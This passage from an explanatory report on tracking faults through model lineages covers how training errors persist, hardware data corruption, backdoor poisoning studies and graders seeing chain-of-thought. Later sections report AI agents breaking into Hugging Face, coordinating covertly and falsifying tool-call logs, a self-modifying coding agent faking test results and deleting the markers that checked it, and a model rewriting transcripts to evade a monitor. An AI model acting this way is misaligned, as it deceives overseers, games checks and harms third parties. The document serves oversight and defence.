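A faulty U3 can pass all of these checks if the developer recorded it truthfully, and U4 will then start from the weights it produced. The fault might come from bad training data, a reward that accidentally graded the model's reasoning, or a chip that miscalculated. In each case, the weights in S3 differ from what they should have been, and the five later updates can shrink, preserve or enlarge this difference.

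### What later training does to an error

Imagine that a developer trains two copies of a model on the same data in the same order. One copy has the correct weights $W_t$, and the other has $W_t + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the error. Both follow the usual rule for a training step, leaving out the random disturbance:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L_t(W_t)$$

Here $\nabla L_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the batch at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Subtracting the correct copy's new weights from the faulty copy's gives the new error:

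$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta \left[ \nabla L_t(W_t + \delta_t) - \nabla L_t(W_t) \right]$$

So the error changes only because the two copies have different gradients. If the error is small, the difference between the gradients is roughly $H_t \delta_t$. The matrix $H_t$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. This gives

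$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, \delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the error as it is. If a fault adds $\delta_s$ to the weights at step $s$, the same rule applies at every later step:

$$\delta_t \approx (I - \eta H_{t-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{s+1})(I - \eta H_s)\, \delta_s$$

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived this product to estimate how a model would have turned out without one of its training examples. They checked the estimates by retraining small models without each of 200 examples in turn, and reported that the method accurately found the influential examples.

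In a direction where the curvature is a constant $h$, each step simply multiplies the error by $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the results are:

| Curvature | Multiplier per step | Error left after 50 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5% | practically none |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 99.5% | 61% |
| −1 | 1.01 | 164% | formula no longer valid |

At a curvature of 10, the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from their best values, so the gradient quickly pushes them back. At 0.01, the error changes the loss so little that training hardly corrects it. Where the curvature is negative, the error can grow, much as two balls that start close together on top of a ridge roll further and further apart. It can also grow where the curvature is above 200, because each correction overshoots by more than the original error.

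### Which errors later data corrects

The curvature depends on the data in the later batches. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a common approximation that builds it from the gradients $g_z$ of the individual examples $z$ in a batch:

$$H_t \delta_t \approx \sum_z (g_z \cdot \delta_t)\, g_z$$

$g_z \cdot \delta_t$ is roughly how much the error changes the loss on example $z$. If it's zero for every example in a batch, the batch does nothing to correct the error. Later training therefore removes errors that affect how well the model predicts the later data, and leaves those that don't. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the influence of an early document about quantum computing fades if many similar documents follow but lasts if few do.

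Suppose U3's data contained an outdated rule about mortgages. If U4 to U8 include plenty of correct mortgage examples, S8 will probably have lost the rule. If they consist of programming exercises, S8 may well still give the outdated advice. (The approximation can't produce negative curvature, so it would miss an error that grows.)

The influence of training data also depends on when in a run the model sees it. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 410 million weights and found that data influenced the final model more during a very brief period at the start and again towards the end than during the long middle stretch. But they measured influence on the loss for general text, so a rare behaviour that the model picked up in the middle could last longer than this average suggests.

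*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that most curvature values in the networks it examined were close to zero, meaning the loss was nearly flat in most directions. A few values were large and depended on the data. In larger networks, the values clustered even more tightly around zero. Training therefore leaves most of a random error in place, but much of what remains may be harmless because an error in a flat direction barely affects the loss on that data. The dangerous errors are those that matter to users but don't affect the loss on later training data or the results of the developer's tests.

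Growing errors are harder to rule out. In small networks, the negative curvature that can make errors grow tends to disappear as training goes on. But *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) tracked the ratio of the largest negative to the largest positive curvature while fine-tuning three language models, and found no consistent pattern.

Developers can now measure curvature in large models too. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, did so for open models with up to 100 billion weights. Multiplying the Hessian by a given error takes only two gradient calculations, one with the weights moved slightly along the error and one with them moved the opposite way. So an engineer who knows how U3 changed the weights can check whether a dataset planned for U9 would correct the error. Granziol and Juarev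 also found that treating each layer's curvature separately, a common shortcut, can give badly wrong results.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the error is small. In the last row of the table, it gives an absurd result: the error grows by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹ in 5,000 steps. Long before that, the two copies would be in parts of the loss surface with different curvatures. Hara and colleagues proved that the formula's inaccuracy stays bounded for simple bowl-shaped losses, but for neural networks their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training, provided the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule and some simplifying assumptions hold. In practice, the formula describes one bad batch better than an entire bad fine-tuning run.

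It also works poorly at the very start of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny change during this phase reliably makes otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect fades quickly as training proceeds. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), an early change of size 10⁻⁷ produced models that behaved differently. This is less of a problem for U3 because it is a later update to a trained model.

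When a model is trained with Adam, a bad gradient disturbs the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. Those averages carry some of the error into the next steps unless the next update resets them.

The formula's biggest gap is in reinforcement learning. It compares two copies of the model that see the same later data, but in reinforcement learning the model writes some of its own training data. If U3 makes the model more flattering, it will write more flattering answers during U4, which the training program will then score. Whether this strengthens or weakens the fault depends on those scores, so curvature alone isn't enough to predict it.

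### When chips miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong result without any error message. It is common enough to matter in large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini training (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

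Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests because of such errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software they used gave identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

Ma and colleagues first copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, so that errors couldn't build up. The largest gradient error was 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. When they stopped copying the weights, the two models drifted steadily apart, yet their training losses stayed nearly identical. One machine made no errors until step 450, then its model drifted away quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers concluded that hardware errors only started the divergence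 and that the shape of the loss surface drove much of the later drift. That fits the formula's growing case, although the machines also kept adding new errors.

The team then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models did about as well as those from a healthy machine, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one set, CosmosQA, three machines produced sudden jumps in the loss. Two jumps came midway through training, and those models recovered to 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 90.8 percent on a healthy machine. The third came near the end, and that model scored zero. Similarly, a fault in the last steps of U3 could leave S3 useless, whereas the effects of an earlier one might fade before anyone saved the snapshot.

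A jump in the loss is a poor guide to lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of two small language models during 1 percent of training steps, then measured both the largest change in the loss and the change left at the end. Errors in several parts of the model caused big jumps that later training mostly repaired. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model uses. These errors barely changed the loss at first. Xia and colleagues therefore calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. Together with checks elsewhere that need less computation, this slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

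*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) studied chips with permanent faults. The researchers simulated defects in a real GPU design, then reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 or 355 million weights. Depending on the number format and model size, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended within 1 percent of the normal perplexity. In some of the others, the loss climbed or training crashed, which an engineer would notice. In a group the researchers call "gradual drift", the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily further from those of a fault-free run. The larger models in this group nevertheless scored lower on two language tests. Faults that began earlier in training did more damage.

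In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) disturbed each of the 15 main matrix calculations in a model with 60 million weights, in turn, for 1,000 steps. Again, the loss mostly stayed near normal even though the weights shifted in every case. They injected errors much more often than real chips produce them, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often.

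Replay is especially useful for detecting hardware errors. If a chip miscalculated during U3, rerunning the update on healthy hardware with the recorded data and settings won't produce the stored S3, even if the log entry is accurate. To be sure of noticing the mismatch, the developer needs exactly repeatable training, because a check that allows for rounding differences could also miss a small hardware error.

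### Planted behaviours and clean training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Later training is unlikely to remove the behaviour if the data never contains the trigger.

In the largest study of this kind, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed a few harmful documents into the training data. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their data.

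These documents were spread throughout training, so the result doesn't show how long a behaviour lasts once the bad data stops. To test this, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a behaviour that made it switch from English to German. They then continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The behaviour worked almost every time at first and weakened only slowly. Three versions that started about equally strong faded at different speeds, and one that initially faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the researchers didn't claim to know why.

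Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that the simplest kind almost vanished, falling to 0 percent in one model and below 5 percent in another. The 0 percent figure is only partly reassuring, because this kind of backdoor hadn't taken hold well in the larger models to begin with. Backdoors designed to last survived the same fine-tuning.

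Even several different kinds of later training may not remove a planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted behaviours during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then put the models through three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, the stronger of two kinds of backdoor was still there at the end. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts and counted one harmful response as a success, so this shows that the behaviour survived but not that it appeared every time.

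Safety training doesn't reliably remove such faults either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which models that had learned to write insecure code in response to a trigger still did so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The formula may explain why some backdoors fade and others don't. Clean data would remove a backdoor to the extent that the weights behind it also affect ordinary answers. This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments measured the curvature.

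### Behaviour can vanish before its basis does

A model may keep what it learned from a faulty update even after the faulty behaviour disappears. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol had several equivalent spellings. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these spellings, in one case three out of six. The models soon stopped producing the other spellings. But when the prompt contained the old spellings, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next almost as well as is theoretically possible. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one showed a similar gap.

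The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate. Halving it doubled the time the models took to stop producing the old spellings but quadrupled the time they took to lose the ability to interpret them. The first effect is easy to explain, because corrections half as big need twice as many steps. The second fits a random drift. Training data varies from batch to batch, so each step also moves the weights by a random amount proportional to $\eta$. Random moves partly cancel out, and after $t$ steps they typically add up to a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Reaching a fixed distance $d$ therefore takes about

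$$t \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

steps. So an error in a flat direction doesn't last forever, even though the gradient hardly touches it. The noise in later training slowly blurs it, along with anything useful stored in similar directions.

If the developer notices the outdated mortgage rule in S3 and includes enough correct examples in U4 to stop S4 from repeating it, S4 will pass its tests. But its weights may still contain most of what the model learned from the bad data, and a later update could conceivably bring it back. Luo and colleagues also found that a pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented the deeper forgetting. Developers sometimes add such a pull to preserve a model's existing skills during fine-tuning, but using S3 as the reference point would help preserve its faults too.

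These experiments used small models and mostly an artificial language. The models had also learned the old spellings thoroughly, and a model might learn a fault less thoroughly from one short update.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

D received only text from S6, but research on "subliminal learning" suggests that removing bad examples from that text isn't always enough to keep out a fault.

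*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher model it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway and worked cat puns into its answers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

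In that experiment the trait came from the teacher's prompt, whereas a fault from U3 would be in S6's weights. A short calculation shows how it could still reach a student that starts from the same base model. Let the base have weights $W$ and the teacher $W + \delta$. On any given text, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight. If the student starts at $W$ and training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the gap between their weights after one small step is

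$$(I - \eta J^\top J)\, \delta$$

This has the same form as the error formula, but now the student is moving towards the faulty model. A small enough step never moves the student further from that model, whatever the text is about. Training on numbers can therefore pass on a trait if the weights behind the trait also slightly affect which numbers the teacher writes. If they don't, $J\delta$ is zero and nothing is passed on, which may partly explain why students only sometimes pick up a trait.

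The calculation depends on a shared starting point. If D started from S2, removing every suspicious sentence from S6's output might not be enough to keep out a fault from U3. If D started from an unrelated model, the calculation doesn't apply, and the main risk comes from the content of the text. D's lineage record therefore needs to include both its base model and the source of its training text.

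Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA adapters. If that's right, a developer who fine-tunes all of D's weights has less to worry about. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so its findings don't establish what happened in the GPT models.

### Testing S8 for a fault from U3

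The most obvious test compares S8 with S7, which can find faults in U8 but would miss an older fault that both snapshots share. The developer should also compare S8 with S2, the last snapshot before U3. Even then, general benchmarks might not reveal the fault. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the 4-billion-weight models with a backdoor averaged 58.5 percent on benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two.

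Testing with more ordinary prompts may not reveal the harmful response. On prompts without the trigger, the same models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of samples. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. On a separate set of ordinary requests for computer commands, the rate was 0.0 percent. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open Qwen model that made it hand over a software project's credentials. The company warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a similar backdoor.

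Comparing weights has the opposite problem, because it can raise false alarms. S8 will be far from S2 after six updates even if all of them were sound. The distance between two sets of weights doesn't show whether the difference matters to users. On most of Ma and colleagues' machines, for example, the drift was harmless.

A good result for S8 is also weak evidence about B2, which branched off at S5. Suppose U7 was the first update after U3 to include correct mortgage examples. S8 might then have lost the outdated rule while B2 still repeats it, because B2 never went through U7. B2 could also have lost the rule while S8 kept it, if B2's own support transcripts corrected it. The developer therefore has to test B2 and D separately.

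The developer's best advantage over an outside tester is the record of U3. If the record lists a set of mortgage transcripts, engineers can read them, write questions about the advice they contain, and put those questions to S2, S3, S8 and B2. An error in S3 that is missing from S2 probably came from U3, and the answers from S8 and B2 show whether it still affects them. This method only finds faults that someone can recognise in the data, so it would miss a trigger that nobody spots or a chip error that left no trace in the transcripts.

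## How a false or incomplete record misleads later decisions

People also rely on the record of U3 when they decide which later versions to release. Suppose the developer approves a new version if its safety score is at most two points below its predecessor's recorded score. S3 scored 71, but an engineer typed 61. S4 then scored 60 and passed, although it was 11 points worse than S3. S5 scored 59 and also passed. Every entry after U3's is accurate, but the typing error lowered the standard for every later version. A fixed minimum of, say, 68 would have stopped S4.

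A statement such as "we kept this out of training" is easier to carry over unchecked from one version to the next than a score, which at least gives later reviewers a number to question. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that something they had meant to keep out of training had got in.

### Graders that saw the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each attempt at a task. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and could keep cheating without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from the graders. Anyone who later treats clean reasoning as a good sign is relying on a record that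 the graders did not see the chain of thought during training.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

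Earlier documents had been more reassuring. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. That may have been true, since Opus 4.5 isn't among the models that Anthropic later named. But a reader could easily have assumed that the practice also held for the next model. Before Anthropic disclosed the error, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

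The judgement may still be right. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out that Anthropic's risk reports don't rely much on the chain of thought. Its article *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* expresses more concern about the repetition. Anthropic had already reported a separate error that exposed reasoning in under 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent this.

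The assessment of Mythos Preview also reuses evidence about its predecessors. Anthropic argues that if earlier models had pursued dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared once many people used them. No such signs appeared, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, so it concludes that the new model is less likely to have such goals. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before because the new model is so much more capable. The grading error only slightly weakens the argument, which depends mostly on what the earlier models did in use. The error would have done much more to weaken an argument based on what those models wrote in their reasoning.

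Nobody knows how much the error changed Mythos Preview. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without revealing it. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 percent of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about zero for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but the model might have improved at this anyway because it is more capable.

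### How many samples would have caught it?

Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 percent of the examples contained reasoning, the chance of drawing at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 0.9998$$

The reader would still have to know that the reasoning should not have been visible. Even if the smaller error affected the full 0.01 percent of examples, reading 100 would give only about a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would require reading about 30,000. Redwood Research therefore also proposes an automatic test, in which software changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the grade changes. Redwood guesses that a process for catching most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it admits it is speculating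 about how Anthropic works.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from the graders, but that praise also rested on an incomplete record. OpenAI built software to detect this kind of exposure, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5 percent of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

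### OpenAI's evidence that little harm resulted

OpenAI first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. It also tracked a score for how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. In separate experiments, it deliberately let graders see reasoning and looked for changes in how models reasoned. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the accidents had in any released model.

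Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, writing that this evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI's overall scores might not change, but researchers would have lost their best evidence that something was wrong. Redwood Research put the chance that the models had learned to hide something like this at about 3 percent, with a question mark.

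The example involves 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent, or 15 attempts in every million. Redwood Research's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The review argues that OpenAI's training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction could contain more training than most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure makes this less certain, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret.

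How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. Redwood Research's staff struggled to judge key claims in the first draft, and OpenAI added the most important missing facts at their request. The staff found the final version reasonable if readers assume that OpenAI's unexplained statements are true, but "absolutely not convincing" if readers assume that the company selected its evidence to reassure them.

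### When later models learn from the same transcripts

Fixing the grader doesn't necessarily protect the next model. Redwood Research warns that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, so a new model could copy an older model's habit of leaving things out. Anthropic describes a long chain of such training, in which Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of the chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

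D could pick up a fault from S6's text in the same way. This also makes a clean scan result easy to misread. The scan might correctly find that no grader saw a new model's reasoning, even though the model learned from thousands of transcripts written by another model whose reasoning graders did see. To prevent this, the developer needs to attach the warning about graders seeing the reasoning to the transcripts as well as to the model that wrote them.

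Training a model on its answers alone can also change how it reasons. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this and the copying of older models matter more than accidental grading of the reasoning. So even a correct record that no grader saw the reasoning would not prove that the reasoning is candid.

### The evidence on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

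The investigators worked from those messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had found. Its timeline is probably good enough to show how the attack grew from day to day, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first.

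Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and wiped the recent record. Other transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity.

OpenAI chose which transcripts the investigators received. It found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in, which would tend to miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. After METR raised this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the action that sent each one, and concluded that the agents in its collection had sent well over 95 percent of the messages. This is a good way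 to check a collection that someone else selected, provided the list of messages is complete.

METR also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, with false entries for tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some known examples. It thinks it unlikely that the agents had made large changes without leaving intermediate attempts behind, but it couldn't rule this out.

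The message archive has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it by 19 July. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but it had no transcripts from those last days. A copy made on 13 July, or a log head held by an outside witness, would have made it much easier to rule out later changes.

Together, these checks strongly support METR's main findings about the scale of the attack and how the agents cooperated. They are much weaker evidence that no agent concealed anything important.

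### Comparing METR's findings with OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, 26 August. It attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with METR's estimate that about 95 percent of the agents ran on the research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

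The two accounts are harder to compare on what led to the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI said the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier and blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI staff told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but OpenAI had limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. A later decision about how early OpenAI should have acted would therefore depend largely on the company's own records.

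OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thinks the safeguards switched off for the tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit.

The investigators couldn't query the research model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that even OpenAI's researchers couldn't use it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but a stored snapshot doesn't help investigators who aren't allowed to run it.

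METR learned about the agents' motives mainly from their reasoning, where agents that tried to falsify their actions wrote openly about doing so. METR suggests this could be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models hadn't learned to write it with graders in mind. OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' reasoning more closely, which would make it depend even more on an accurate record of which graders saw that reasoning during training.

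### A coding agent's false test log

A false record can also mislead the AI system that wrote it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The Japanese company developed the agent in 2025 with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The weights of the agent's language model stay fixed, so each update changes only the code around the model. The software tests every new version on programming problems and stores the working ones in an archive. Later versions can descend from any archived version, but the software selects high-scoring ones more often.

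*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which the agent ran no tests but wrote a log showing that it had run a set and passed them all. The log became part of the agent's input for its next step, so the agent continued as if its code changes had passed. One invented log printed in the paper lists six tests and a total running time of 0.001 seconds. The researchers saw this when the model's input had become very long, which suggests a malfunction more than an attempt to deceive.

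They then asked the system to fix the problem itself. Its software inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was probably imitating a tool call, and that version lost points. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers that the checking program looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone.

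Since the software favours high scorers as parents, the false score would also have given that version a better chance of producing descendants. The researchers caught the trick because the archive contained every change to the code, including the deletion. (Sakana AI credits the archive with exposing this trick, not the earlier false test log.)

The agent could rewrite the code that inserted the markers but not the software that maintained the archive, so only the archive remained reliable. This small but unusually clear example shows why a system shouldn't write or hold the record of its own actions.

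### Separating the recorder from the AI system

A record can be false even when it is stored separately from the agent's machine. The agents in the Hugging Face attack could edit some log files on their own machines, but OpenAI gave METR transcripts from a separate record. METR found no sign that agents had edited those transcripts afterwards, yet some contained false tool calls because the information was already wrong when it reached the recorder. A recorder therefore has to observe each action at a point the agent can't tamper with.

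Hiding how the checks work also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that their system cheated more often when it could see the functions that checked for false tool calls. Anthropic got a similar result when it asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that Anthropic's monitoring software would be less likely to detect the cheating. With one attempt, the model never got a case below the level that Anthropic would have treated as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40 percent of cases. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

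Both precautions become harder to maintain as AI agents take over more development work. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview for work on model training, security and deployment safeguards, but doesn't let it manage access permissions. Even so, an agent that improves a monitoring program has to read it, and an agent that prepares a training run may be able to write the run's lineage record faster than anyone else.

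In the U3 example, the developer could let an agent choose the data and request the run, while a separate service carries it out. This service would hash the files as it loads them, write the log entry and send the new log head to a witness. The agent wouldn't have the service's password or permission to change the service's code. It could still write a summary, but nobody should treat it as evidence without checking it. Google Research's *Science One Framework* proposes a similar standard for research by AI systems. Every claim must link to recorded evidence that supports it, such as a line in an experiment's log or the code that actually ran. The claim "S8 passed its safety test" would then have to link to the testing service's own entry, which would include the hash of S8.

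A separate recorder wouldn't automatically have prevented the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, where no AI agent had falsified anything. If it had logged only what the engineers intended, its record would have contained the same mistake. It has to store what each grader actually received, or at least enough samples to test. Engineers can also search this data later for faults that nobody knew about during training.

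Errors can also arise when the records are analyzed. METR's transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so its investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts and missed a large amount of data while making a chart. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

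Avoiding AI altogether would have been worse, since METR says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would at least have had no part in the attack, and investigators could compare its findings with GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two models might still make some of the same mistakes, so people would have to check a sample of the original transcripts.

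The recording service needs closer human attention than most of the code around it. Redwood Research expects AI systems to overlook faults like the grading errors, because at present they mainly try to do well on whatever their developers might check. If agents write most of a company's code, one of them may well offer to write the recorder too. A program that hashes files and adds entries to a log can be short enough for two engineers to read in full and reread whenever someone proposes a change.

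## Finding every affected version and repairing it

A reliable record can show that U3 went wrong, but the developer still has to find everything that depends on U3 and decide what to do about it. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) addresses a similar problem in databases, where an attacker has inserted a false transaction, such as a forged deposit. Restoring a backup from before the deposit would remove it, but also every honest payment made since the backup. The paper instead proposes undoing only the forged deposit and the transactions it affected. A later transaction is affected if it read a value that the deposit, or another affected transaction, had written.

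Eight years later, Kim, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to whole computers in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. Their program, Retro, records which process read or changed which file, and relies on copies of the files saved at intervals. Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file. Retro restores the older file, leaves out Eve's action, and repeats the legitimate actions that depended on it. It skips any action whose relevant input hasn't changed. If Alice logged in after the attack, Retro doesn't need to repeat her login, because Eve never touched Alice's line of the file.

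Retro repaired six of ten test attacks without help. In two others the user had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the last two someone had to redo some work by hand. Recording slowed the software on a website for submitting conference papers by 35 percent and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. Retro deletes its oldest logs when it needs space, and it can't undo an attack older than the logs it still has.

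The same approach works for models:

```
1. Find the earliest bad entry or update.
2. List the models made directly from it.
3. Add every child of a listed model, whatever the type of link,
   until the list stops growing.
4. For each listed model, work out what is wrong: its weights,
   its record or its approval.
5. Choose a repair for each one, carry it out and test the result.
6. Append a correction to the log, leaving the old entry as it is.
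```

### Finding the earliest bad update

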